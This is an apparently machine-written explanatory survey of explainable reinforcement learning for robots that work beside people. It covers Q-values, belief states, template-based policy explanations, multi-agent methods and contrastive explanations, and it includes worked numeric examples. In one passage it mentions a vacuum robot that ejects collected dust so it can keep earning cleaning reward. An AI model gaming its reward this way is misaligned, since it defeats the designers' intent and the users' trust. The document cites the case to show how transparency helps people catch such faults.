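# Transparency and Explainability in Robot Reinforcement Learning: Showing a Robot's Internal State to Human Collaborators

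## What does it mean for a learning robot to be transparent?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, self-driving vehicles and robot arms. Robots increasingly share a workspace with people, and a robot is transparent to the degree that those people can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explainable reinforcement learning, the research field that tries to increase transparency, has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers, the latest from 2024.

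People ask robots ordinary questions. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink and then sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. She may ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry), how a drink from a warm shelf will end up cold (in a cup, with ice), and why it passed the refrigerator. "Why" can mean "how come?", and the answer is that her brother drank the cold one this morning. It can also mean "what for?", and the answer might be that she will want a cold one when she goes out later. People seldom need to ask each other what they are doing, because they share a type of body and much background knowledge, but they often need to ask a robot.

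A robot that learned by reinforcement has no such answers in store. It has numbers.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. There is a set of states, where a state is a list of features that describes the situation at one moment (joint angles, grip force, the position of a hand). There is a set of actions. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. The robot's policy is the rule, usually learned, that gives its action in each state. Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, which means maximising the return:

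G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted future reward the robot expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Many robots simply pick the action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a robot arm is holding a part next to a person at a workbench, and in its current state the Q-value is 6 for handing the part over and 5 for waiting. The arm hands over the part because that action has the higher value. These values fully determine the action, but a person who reads them on a screen still can't tell why the arm prefers it. The arm might be responding to her open hand, a penalty for delay, or the strain of holding something heavy, any of which could produce the same values. The gap of 1 also doesn't measure how sure the robot is. If its designers had multiplied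 every reward by ten, the values would be 60 and 50, and the arm would behave exactly as before. Sakai and Nagai make the general point that a visible policy shows which action the robot takes in which state, but the only reason it gives is that the action should maximise cumulative reward.

Often the robot cannot observe everything that matters. A camera may show an open hand but not whether the person is ready to take the part. A partially observable Markov decision process models such cases, in which observations give only partial information about the state. The robot can keep a belief state, which consists of the probabilities it assigns to what it cannot observe directly. After each action and observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the possibilities that fit the new observation.

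Suppose handing over is worth 8 if the person is ready and −2 if she is not, while waiting is worth 5 either way. If the robot puts the probability that she is ready at 0.8, the Q-value for handing over is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6. At a probability of 0.7 it falls to 5, and below that the robot waits. A person who sees this calculation can tell what the decision depends on and how to change it, which she could not learn from the two Q-values, 6 and 5, alone.

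### What could a robot show?

The robot's internal state consists of the beliefs, Q-values, goals, uncertainty and current subtask it has while it decides. Its designers could also expose the observations used in the decision, the reward that shaped it, and the whole policy.

| What the robot could show | In the hand-over | What the person could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | An open hand, 40 cm away | Notice a sensor fault, or something the robot missed |
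| Beliefs | Probability 0.8 that she is ready | Correct a wrong belief with a word or a gesture |
| Q-values | 6 for handing over, 5 for waiting | See which action ranks higher, and little else |
| Reward | Credit for a delivery, penalties for a drop and for delay | Judge whether the robot pursues the right thing |
| Policy | Hand over when the probability of readiness exceeds 0.7 | Predict what it will do in situations that have not come up |
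| Current subtask | Delivering the third part of five | Time her own work to fit |
| Uncertainty | Few past trials with a part this heavy | Decide when to watch closely or take over |

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have drawn up similar lists. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, compared several and found broad agreement that people need to know the system's current state, goals, plans and progress. Some lists add the raw data the system uses, so that a teammate can notice what it overlooks. Uncertainty can enter through the data (a blurred camera image), the interpretation (a wave that the robot mistakes for a request), the projection (a wrong guess at the person's next move) and the decision, since even the best available action may fail.

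Not every robot has explicit beliefs, goals or plans to show. Some older designs, known as belief-desire-intention agents, store beliefs and goals as symbols and log them, so a program can look up the belief or goal behind an action and put it into a sentence. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) contrast these with reactive agents, which choose one action at a time and have no model of the world. They class model-free reinforcement learning, which learns directly from rewards without a model of what actions lead to, as reactive. A robot trained this way has no stored plan to report. Many learning robots also lack an explicit belief state. A recurrent neural network, for example, carries information from past observations in its internal activations, where no single number represents a belief such as "she is ready".

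Sakai and Nagai warn that a complete account of a robot's actions would be far more than users can take in, and the right amount of detail depends on what they already know and how much they trust the robot.

### Three levels of situation awareness

One way to choose is to start from what the person needs. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The idea came from aviation, where cockpit automation had made it hard for pilots to track what the aircraft was doing. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) restates the three levels for an AI system as what the system decided, why it decided that, and what it will decide when a similar state comes up again.

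At the workbench, the person reaches level 1 when she notices that the arm has started to extend with the part. She reaches level 2 when she understands that the arm is extending because the robot takes her open hand as a sign that she is ready, and level 3 when she can predict that it will hold back if she picks up a screwdriver. With only the two Q-values, she gets no further than level 1.

The levels can also be measured. The usual test is to pause a simulation at a random moment, blank the display and ask the person factual questions. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) adapted this test to a simulated robot teammate in the video game Minecraft. For level 3, they asked what the robot would do next, what it would do if the inputs were different, and which inputs would lead to an action the person wanted. Guessing the next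 move from habit is not enough to answer all three questions. Because interruptions can distract people and hurt their performance, the researchers measured awareness in one experiment and teamwork in another.

The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, many of them in military operations and aviation, in which situation awareness predicted performance. This suggests that awareness matters, but the finding is a correlation and concerns awareness of a whole situation. It does not show that adding a robot's internal state to what a person must watch will improve her work.

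### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Writers use the terms transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability loosely. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, collected published definitions and found that each term had at least once meant how understandable a system is to humans. He proposes that a transparent system discloses information, an explainable one clarifies it, and interpretability and understandability describe what the user ends up knowing. The National Academies instead define transparency by the result, as how understandable and predictable the system is. They say that both a real-time display of what the system is doing and later explanations of why it did it contribute to transparency.

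An arm that shows "6" and "5" on a screen is transparent to that extent by Verhagen's definition. By the National Academies' definition, it is transparent only if the display helps the person beside it understand and predict it better. The second definition is more useful for people who have to work with the robot, because it makes transparency something to measure in the person. An explanation is then a message, in words, pictures or signals, that the robot gives to make its behaviour understood, and it may fail. Interpretability, in most of the reinforcement learning literature, is a property of the policy's form that lets a person follow how it reaches an action by inspecting it. A robot may be transparent without giving an explanation, as when it reaches slowly and obviously towards an open hand. A policy can also be interpretable without making the robot transparent, since a decision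 tree with a thousand branches can be read line by line but is useless for predicting anything in time.

A local explanation covers one decision ("I am handing this over because your hand is free"), and a global one covers the whole policy ("I hand parts over whenever your hand is free, and otherwise I wait"). Saulières counted 176 works on explaining policies, 90 on explaining single actions, and only 13 on explaining sequences of actions. This gap is odd from a collaborator's point of view, since most shared tasks are sequences.

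Designers can build a policy in a readable form from the start, such as a short list of rules, or train an opaque policy and add explanations afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc explanation doesn't change the robot's performance, but its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the action, can be poor. In a small demonstration in *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots*, Oh (2025) trained a simple linear model to copy a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network reached the maximum score of 500, but the copy had a fidelity score of 49%. The task allows only two actions, pushing left or right, so if that score counts matching actions, the copy did no better than random guessing. The copy would have misled anyone who used it to understand the network.

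### Why is this harder than explaining a classifier?

Most explanation methods were developed for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. If a diagnostic program reports influenza and highlights joint pain as the basis, a doctor can check that against what she knows. Much of this approach also works for a single decision by a robot, since a policy also takes in features and produces one output. But Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it misses much of what drives the behaviour. In their example, a program moves around a grid, picks up a coloured key and must reach the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, which carries a small risk of a large penalty. The program may move right because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is several moves away in that direction, or because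 its objectives put speed above safety. A map of which squares mattered to the current decision would leave out most of this information.

A Q-value includes discounted future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the sixth step contributes 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. A Q-value of 6 for handing over may therefore come almost entirely from a reward that has not arrived yet and that nobody in the room can see.

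A classifier's outputs come in human terms because it learns from examples that people have labelled, but a robot learns from its own interactions, and its state may be a few hundred sensor readings, none of them labelled "she is ready". Gajcin and Dusparic expect explanation methods that rely on a labelled training set to need adjustment for the same reason. Someone also has to supply the words for the robot's state. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah did this in 2017 with yes-or-no tests on the state, each paired with a phrase.

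Finally, the policy may change while the person is still getting used to it. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the robot revises its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1 and the arm drops the part during a hand-over, which ends the task with a reward of −10. The new Q-value for handing over is 6 + 0.1 × (−10 − 6) = 4.4. That is below the Q-value of 5 for waiting, so the next time the arm reaches the same state, it waits. A person who had correctly learned to expect a hand-over is now wrong. The National Academies expect it to become increasingly difficult to train people to hold accurate mental models of systems that keep learning.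 Designers can avoid the problem until the next update by freezing the policy before the robot goes to work.

### What transparency is supposed to achieve

Advocates of transparent robots make several claims for them, and it is worth being clear about what would count as evidence for each.

The most common argument for transparency concerns the mental model, a person's picture of how the robot works, which she uses to predict what it will do. Verhagen writes that without explanations, people attribute beliefs and goals to the robot that it does not have. With explanations, according to Sado and colleagues, users learn what the robot can and cannot do, and fewer interactions fail. In a team, the hope is for a shared mental model, which Paleja and colleagues describe as common expectations about how the team will coordinate, what each strategy will lead to, and who does what. If these claims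 are right, a person who has received explanations should be better at predicting the robot's actions, which can be tested. Asking her whether she liked the explanations does not test this. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that users considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped.

The claim that transparency helps people find faults is more modest and perhaps easier to believe. A learning robot can find ways to collect reward that its designers never intended. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning. Someone who can see what the robot is rewarded for might catch this. Researchers could test the claim by planting a fault and checking whether people with explanations find it sooner or more often than people without them.

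Claims about trust need the most care. Collaborators need calibrated trust, meaning trust that is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not, but studies often measure only whether trust went up. The National Academies found that explanations tend to increase trust, at the risk of over-reliance, and that trust can rise even when the explanation gives the person no meaningful new information. A higher trust rating can therefore accompany a worse outcome. A convincing study has to include occasions when the robot is wrong and test whether people then decline to follow it.

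Explanations also take attention, which a person in the middle of a task may not have to spare, and experiments on teamwork have found that the benefits depend on who is on the team. Yet little of the research tests explanations on people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 (23%) included a user study. According to a figure Verhagen cites, less than 1% of studies in explainable AI as a whole test empirically whether explanations work, and the participants are often laypeople rather than people who would use the system in their jobs.

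## How can a robot say when it will act, and why it did not?

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that describes a robot's policy in words. It runs the robot, logs what the robot does in each situation, and compresses the log into a sentence. The system is meant for people who work with a robot but share no language with it for plans or reasons. Hayes and Shah argue that even someone who can read the robot's control code may learn nothing useful from it, especially if the policy came from statistical learning.

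The system accepts three questions, each with a blank to fill in:

- "When do you …?"
- "Why didn't you …?"
- "What will you do when …?"

"When" and "what" questions are about the policy in general, so their answers are global explanations. A "why didn't you" question is about one occasion, so its answer is a local explanation.

### From a log to a sentence

A programmer first annotates the robot's code, marking the variables that describe the robot's situation and the functions that carry out its actions. The system then logs the value of each marked variable and every call to a marked function. Because it does not need access to the inside of the policy, Hayes and Shah could use it on hand-written rules, a table of learned values and a deep neural network.

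The system builds a behaviour graph from the log. Each node is a state the robot has been in, and each edge is a transition it has made. The system uses the counts to calculate the probability of each action and each next state. The graph resembles a Markov decision process, except that its probabilities come from observation and it has no reward.

The nodes are still lists of numbers, and communicable predicates turn them into words. A communicable predicate is a yes-or-no test on the robot's state, with one plain phrase for yes, such as "the part is within reach", and another for no. With three predicates, every state becomes a string of three digits, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

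Suppose a worker asks a robot, "When do you inspect?" *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021), a master's thesis, adapts an earlier method for answering this kind of question. The system finds the action the robot took most often in each state. States where that action is inspecting become targets, and the rest become non-targets. The system converts the states to strings of digits and looks for the shortest logical formula that is true of every target and false of every non-target. It then replaces each condition in the formula with the phrase assigned to it and puts the result into the template "I inspect when …"

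To answer "Why didn't you inspect?", the system searches outward from the state the robot was in, up to a set number of transitions, for states in which it usually inspects. It then derives a formula that distinguishes the robot's state from those states, which explains why it did not inspect, and a second that distinguishes those states from the others nearby, which describes when it does. The answer reads "I did not inspect because … I inspect when …"

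To answer "What will you do when the feed is on?", it collects every state that fits the condition, groups these states by the robot's usual action, and describes each group. If there are too many different actions, it returns an error message instead of a long list.

### A worked example with three predicates

For example, a robot might inspect parts as they arrive on a feed. Its predicates are "feed on", "part detected" and "part reachable", in that order, and its log contains five of the eight possible combinations.

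| Combination | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| 111 | The robot inspects |
| 000, 100, 110, 011 | The robot does not inspect |
| 001, 010, 101 | Nothing, because these never occurred |

The system finds the shortest formula using Quine-McCluskey minimisation. This algorithm merges pairs of strings that differ in a single digit, replacing that digit with a dash to show that the predicate doesn't matter. It repeats this until no more strings can be merged, then picks the smallest set of strings that covers all the targets. It can treat a combination that never occurred as either a target or a non-target, whichever makes the formula shorter.

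Here the algorithm can merge 111 with the unseen 101, which gives 1-1. It cannot merge 111 with 110 or 011, because the robot does not inspect in those states. It also cannot shorten 1-1 further, since that would bring in 011. The unseen combinations also produce the strings -01 and 010, but the algorithm discards them because neither covers 111. This leaves 1-1, which means "I inspect when the feed is on and the part is reachable."

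No single condition would be enough. "Feed on" is wrong for 100 and 110, "part detected" is wrong for 110 and 011, and "part reachable" is wrong for 011.

The rule omits "part detected" because the robot was never in state 101, where the feed is on and a part is within reach but not detected. The robot's program may well test for detection, but there is no evidence of this in the log. Suppose the camera then fails and puts the robot in that state. A worker who has learned the rule expects an inspection, but the robot does nothing. If she asks why, the log now contains the new observation, which blocks the merge that removed the condition. The answer therefore gives the missing detection as the reason and includes detection in the rule, though this information would have been more useful to her before the camera failed.

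The shortest reason can also be incomplete. In state 100, the feed is on, but the robot has not detected a part and cannot reach one. Either missing condition distinguishes this state from 111, so the robot's shortest answer gives only one of them. If the robot answers "because no part is detected" and the worker fixes that, the robot moves to state 110, where it still does not inspect because it cannot reach the part.

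### Three case studies and a planted fault

Hayes and Shah tried their system on three controllers. One ran a delivery robot in a grid world, using a policy learned in table form. Each added predicate doubles the number of combinations, so many are soon missing from the log. Some of these may be impossible, but the minimisation treats them the same way as combinations that are possible but unseen.

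Another was CartPole, the pole-balancing task that Oh also used, with a neural network as the policy. CartPole's state consists of continuous quantities like the pole's angle, so whoever writes the predicates has to decide where a condition such as "leaning left" begins. The last was a hand-coded inspection robot.

In each case they compared the system's description with an expert's. A match shows that the sentences make sense to someone who already understands the controller. This is a fair first test, but it is little evidence that a newcomer would understand them. The inspection robot is the most informative of the three cases because a reader can check the generated rule against the code. Judging from how the minimisation works, unseen combinations are a likely cause when the generated description is shorter than the expert's, as in the worked example.

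Hayes and Shah also planted a fault, and the answer to a "why didn't you" question showed where it was. This could also work on the robot in the worked example. If the feed sensor sticks at "off" while a part is in view and within reach, the robot is in state 011, and it answers that it did not inspect because the feed is off. A worker who can see the feed running then knows which sensor to check. But this works only if there is a predicate for whatever has broken. If the gripper jammed and no predicate described it, the system would either find no difference to report or pick an irrelevant one.

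The abstract presents the system as a way to help non-experts diagnose faults. Hayes and Shah ran no experiments with people, so in 2017 this claim was plausible but untested.

### What the robot does, and why

A year later, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, called the method important pioneering work but raised two objections. The first is that its lists of predicates and actions become too long to follow in larger problems. The second is that it presents correlations between states and actions, which show a user what the robot does but don't explain why in terms of its rewards or the consequences of its actions. Their own method describes those consequences.

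The second objection is correct, since the behaviour graph contains no reward and the system does not use what follows an action when it composes an answer. Sakai and Nagai's user, who wondered why the robot passed the refrigerator, might learn that there was no cold drink in it, if somebody had written a predicate for that, but she could never learn what the robot was trying to achieve. A correct rule is enough for someone who only needs to predict the robot or keep out of its way, but not for someone who suspects that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

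The word "because" in these answers implies that the robot would have acted if the condition had been different. The log isn't enough to establish this, since it records only that the condition was different on the occasions when the robot did act. An engineer can check a hand-coded robot by reading its program, but with a neural network she would have to change the condition and see whether the robot acts.

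The predicates are another weak point, because the system will produce a fluent sentence even when the test behind it is wrong. Iucci prints a predicate that pairs the phrase "the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" with a test for whether the robot's speed is fast. This is presumably a slip in the text and not in the program he ran, but if it were in the program, a listener would have no way to tell.

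Tabrez (2024), in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, writes that current policy explanation methods need extensive hand engineering for each domain and are sensitive to changes in the environment. Tabrez, who has published with Hayes, also says the 2017 method takes a lot of computation. His replacement treats finding a short description as a set cover problem and uses integer programming to choose the fewest descriptions that together cover all the target states. He reports that, on robotic cleaning and emergency evacuation tasks, it is fast enough to use while a robot is running. Experiments with people were still under way when he wrote.

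### Near-ties in a warehouse

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Iucci, Hata and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to robots that share a workplace with people. Iucci's thesis, which all four of his co-authors helped supervise, appears to describe the same project in detail. It uses the 2017 algorithms almost unchanged, along with a separate technique that splits the reward into parts. The thesis is useful here mainly because it publishes the numbers behind the robot's explanations.

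In a simulated warehouse, a navigation module chooses the robot's route and speed. The learned policy multiplies that speed by one of twelve factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4, to reduce the risk of a collision. Iucci wrote six predicates. Three indicate whether the nearest obstacle is in a critical zone (within 0.295 m), a warning zone (up to 0.622 m) or a safe zone, and three indicate whether the robot's speed is slow, medium or fast. Only one predicate in each group can be true at a time, so there are nine states. He also grouped the twelve factors into four named actions: stop, slow down, keep the same speed and speed up.

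When asked for its entire policy, the robot gives four short rules. It stops if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone and slows down if the obstacle is in the warning zone. If the obstacle is in the safe zone, the robot keeps the same speed when it is slow and speeds up otherwise. These rules are easy to follow, but each gives only the robot's most frequent action in a state, and Iucci's counts show how often it did something else.

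| Situation | Generated rule | Stop | Slow down | Keep speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical zone, fast | Stop | 47.4% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Warning zone, medium speed | Slow down | 11.2% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 28.5% |
| Safe zone, slow | Keep speed | 5.9% | 30.3% | 32.7% | 31.1% |
| Safe zone, medium speed | Speed up | 7.3% | 30.6% | 29.9% | 32.2% |

At medium speed in the warning zone, the robot slowed down in 366 decisions and kept the same speed in 363. If two of the decisions to slow down had gone the other way, the robot would have given a different rule. Its rule for the critical zone was "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone," but it stopped in only about 46% of decisions across the whole zone. A person who took that rule as a promise might step in front of the robot when it was not going to stop.

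The answers to "why didn't you" questions have the same problem. In Iucci's example, the robot is in the safe zone at medium speed and has just sped up. Asked why it did not slow down, it answers that the nearest obstacle is in the safe zone, and that it slows down when the obstacle is in the warning zone. Yet at medium speed it slowed down slightly more often in the safe zone (30.6%) than in the warning zone (30.3%), so the zone does not explain why it did not slow down.

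Some of this spread comes from the log, which covers a couple of days during which the robot was still learning. Some probably comes from the predicates. Iucci left out the obstacle's direction to keep the number of states down, although the robot's reward depends on that direction. The grouping of actions also matters, because "slow down" covers five of the twelve factors, "keep speed" and "speed up" cover three each, and "stop" covers one. Iucci finds it limiting to consider only the most frequent action. Adding that action's frequency to each sentence would be a simple remedy.

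The method is more convincing when a developer uses it. After only 1,000 training steps, the robot answered that at high speed it would speed up if the nearest obstacle was in the critical zone. This is clearly dangerous, whatever the percentages behind the answer. Iucci also noticed that the trained robot keeps its speed when it is slow and nothing is near, and he proposed adding a penalty to the reward function to correct this. The margin behind that rule is also narrow (32.7% against 31.1% for speeding up), but the robot is inefficient in that state either way. The thesis concludes that the explanations built trust in the robot's choices, but it reports no study with users.

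### Explaining a team of robots

A team raises the cost of the method sharply. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to robots that learn to work together, such as a drone and two ground vehicles on a search and rescue mission. If N robots each have F predicates, the formula has N × F variables, and the number of steps in Quine-McCluskey minimisation grows in proportion to

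3^(N×F) / ln(N×F)

In the worst case, this number is about 400 for one robot with six predicates, 134 million for three such robots, and 89 billion for four. Running time also rose sharply in the experiments. A direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method answered a "when" question for three search and rescue robots in 72 milliseconds, but had not finished after an hour for a larger mission with four robots.

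The direct adaptation also produced poor answers. The drone and one ground vehicle must work together to rescue the victim. But according to the generated explanation, the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue, and the explanation omits the need for a ground vehicle. Minimisation searches for any short formula that separates the two sets of states, and in a team those sets differ in many accidental ways.

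Boggess and colleagues fixed both problems with a filter. For each action, someone specifies in advance the relevant robots, predicates and joint actions, and the system ignores the rest. With the filter, the question that had timed out took 31 milliseconds, and a warehouse with 19 robots took under four seconds. The answers now named the robots that have to cooperate. The rest of the design closely follows Hayes and Shah's, including the three types of question, the minimisation and the sentence templates. It also depends on hand-written knowledge, as theirs did, and the filter requires more of it.

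They also tested the explanations on 116 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation and used them to answer questions about what robots on a map would do. Participants got an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions right with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the direct adaptation. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, including trust.

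This is good evidence that irrelevant conditions make an explanation hard to use. The reported significance is somewhat overstated, because the test's 1,390 degrees of freedom imply that it treated 1,392 answers from 116 people as independent, and answers from the same person are not. The gap is large enough that this hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the explanation stayed on the screen, so participants applied a written rule to a picture and didn't have to remember it while working. There was also no group without an explanation.

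The same team's *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) lets a user propose a whole plan as a sequence of tasks, and explains every point where the plan fails. An older method that the team adapted for comparison explains only the first failure.

### Robots that cannot see the whole picture

In the 2022 system, a single joint policy controls all the robots with full knowledge of the situation. Real teams often lack the communication this requires. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) addresses teams in which each robot has its own policy, observes only its surroundings and shares no clock with the others. It may then be impossible to tell from the logs whether one robot finished task B before two others finished task C.

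Their system represents each run as a Hasse diagram, a chart in which arrows lead from each task to the tasks that came after it. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order is unknown. To answer "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?", the system marks every task whose order relative to C is unknown as uncertain, then runs the same Quine-McCluskey minimisation as before. It uses "must" for the certain conditions and "may" for the uncertain ones. In one sample answer, task A is required and "task B may need to be completed". Hayes and Shah's templates could not express this uncertainty.

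For comparison, Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the answers. For nine search and rescue robots with seven tasks, the merged answer contained 54 conditions, while the new method produced 9 certain and 2 uncertain ones. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the merged answer contained 267 conditions, while the new method produced 153, all uncertain. Both warehouse answers are too long for anyone to use. There may be no short, true answer when robots coordinate so little.

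In a study with 21 people, participants predicted the robots' behaviour more accurately with the new explanations for all three types of question, by more than two standard deviations in each case. They took no longer to answer, so the "may" conditions did not slow them down. They also rated the new explanations higher on every scale. However, the mission had only four robots and four tasks, so nobody had to read anything like the warehouse answer. The comparison also favoured the new explanations, because the merged answers cannot express uncertainty and Hayes and Shah did not design their method for teams.

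A parallel study with 20 people tested summaries based on the Hasse diagrams, presented as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules. Participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with these summaries, against 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. Although they learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the new ones higher than the flowcharts only for completeness.

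### Replacing the templates with a language model

Boggess and colleagues suggest using large language models to make such explanations clearer. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already tried this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, arguing that sentence templates limit what an explanation can express. Like Hayes and Shah, they use only observed states and actions. They train a decision tree to imitate the robot's policy. To explain a decision, they take the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the chosen action and give them to a language model, along with a description of the task and some examples.

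The model can draw conclusions that a template cannot. In another simulated rescue mission, one robot clears rubble and may either search every room first or remove rubble as it finds it. If the path contains only tests for unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the robot is exploring and ignoring the rubble for now. This inference partly supplies van der Waa and colleagues' missing "why", but it is a guess about intent. An expert checked GPT-4's explanations for cases in which a searching robot had a distant goal. GPT-4 identified the robot's strategy correctly in 90% of cases but its particular goal in only 25%. Each percentage is based on 20 cases.

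People who read these explanations predicted the robot's next actions more accurately, and found the explanations as helpful for this as a human expert's. Giving the model the decision path instead of raw examples of the robot's behaviour also reduced the number of invented facts, but Zhang and colleagues found that lay participants had trouble spotting those that remained. A template can give a misleading rule, as Iucci's robot did, but someone can check the predicate behind every condition in the rule.

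## How can a robot compare its plan with the one a person expected?

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and listed this first among four findings that Miller believed most AI researchers did not know.

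The fact is what the robot does, and the foil is what the person expected. Suppose the robot arm at the workbench is holding a part and waiting. If the person asks, "Why are you waiting instead of handing me the part?", a good answer might be that she has a screwdriver in her hand. That answer wouldn't help if she had asked, "Why are you waiting instead of putting the part down?" The reason then might be that the bench is full. The fact is the same in both questions, but the relevant reason depends on the foil.

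Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gives two reasons why contrast helps. People ask why one thing happened rather than another when something surprises them, so the alternative they name (the foil) reveals what they expected and where their mental model went wrong. The answer can also be short, because it only has to cover the differences between what happened (the fact) and the foil. If a program labels a bird as a crow and someone asks why not a magpie, the answer can mention that magpies have white colouring and leave out the beak and feathers, which both birds have.

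People often don't state the foil. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions that 100 people wanted to ask household robots after watching short videos or reading reports of the robots' work. About a tenth were why-questions, and only 28% of these stated a contrast, such as why the robot picked an orange and not another fruit. For the rest, a robot would have to guess the foil, perhaps from the other fruit on the table. Participants rated why-questions second lowest in importance among twelve categories. They cared most about how the robot would deal with possible problems.

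### From coordinates to consequences

Van der Waa and colleagues answer a contrastive question by simulating both courses of action and reporting how their consequences differ. In their example, a simulated robot starts at the bottom left of a small grid and has to reach a goal at the top right. The grid has a forest and an area with traps and a monster that moves towards the robot once the robot enters that area. The run ends if the robot steps into a trap or next to the monster.

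The robot receives a small penalty for each step, a slightly larger one in the forest, a large one for a trap or the monster, and a large reward at the goal. A trap and the monster carry the same penalty, so even someone who saw these numbers could not tell which one the robot was avoiding.

Two translations make the simulation readable to a person. The first converts each state into concepts such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest", which work like Hayes and Shah's predicates. The robot can train classifiers to recognise these concepts while it explores. The second takes the concepts and an action and gives the probabilities of certain outcomes, such as reaching the goal, falling into a trap, ending up next to the monster or entering the forest. The designer marks each outcome as good or bad, which affects only how the explanation presents it. The robot still learns from the original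 states and rewards, so neither translation changes its policy. As with the predicates, an answer can include only what somebody has listed.

### From a question to a foil policy

Suppose a user asks why the robot goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. To simulate this foil, the robot needs an action for every state it might reach along the way. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore turn the question into a foil policy. They take the Q-values the robot has learned, Q_t, and add a second value function, Q_I, which represents what the user asked about:

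Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The robot then chooses actions from Q_f in its usual way. Q_I should make "right" more attractive than the learned action until the concept "wall on the right" becomes true, and then do the same for "up".

Van der Waa and colleagues prefer to add values rather than force the robot to follow the user's instructions exactly, even though forcing it would be simpler. With added values, the result still depends on how the robot chooses its actions, so it shows how the robot would actually behave. The robot may also depart from the instructions for a step if this lets it follow more of them later.

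The robot trains Q_I in simulation, using a special reward for the action the user asked about:

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (γ_f / γ) × w(sᵢ, s_t) × [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

Here s_t is the robot's current state, sᵢ is a state in the simulation, a_f is the action from the user's question, and a_t is the action the robot has learned. The robot's own discount factor is γ, and Q_I has a separate one, γ_f. The positive number ε controls how strongly the robot should prefer the user's action. The weight w is a Gaussian function of the distance d between the simulated state and the current one:

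w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

If σ is 2, the weight is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 2, 0.018 at distance 4 and about 0.0001 at distance 6. As the weight falls, the foil has less influence and the robot gradually returns to its learned policy. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, or six here.

Fading suits a question about the next few moves, since someone who asks "Why not go right here?" is probably not proposing a new route for the whole journey. But the designer has to match σ to the question. If the wall in the example were ten squares away, the foil would fade long before the robot reached the wall, so the simulation would never test the second half of the user's suggestion.

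### An error in the printed reward

Van der Waa and colleagues intend R_I to give the user's action enough extra reward to overtake the learned action. The formula as printed does not do this, because the bracket subtracts the learned action's reward from that of the user's action. Suppose the user's action leads into the forest and earns −2, while the learned action earns −1. The bracket is then −2 − (−1) = −1, so the bonus is negative and makes the robot even less likely to follow the foil.

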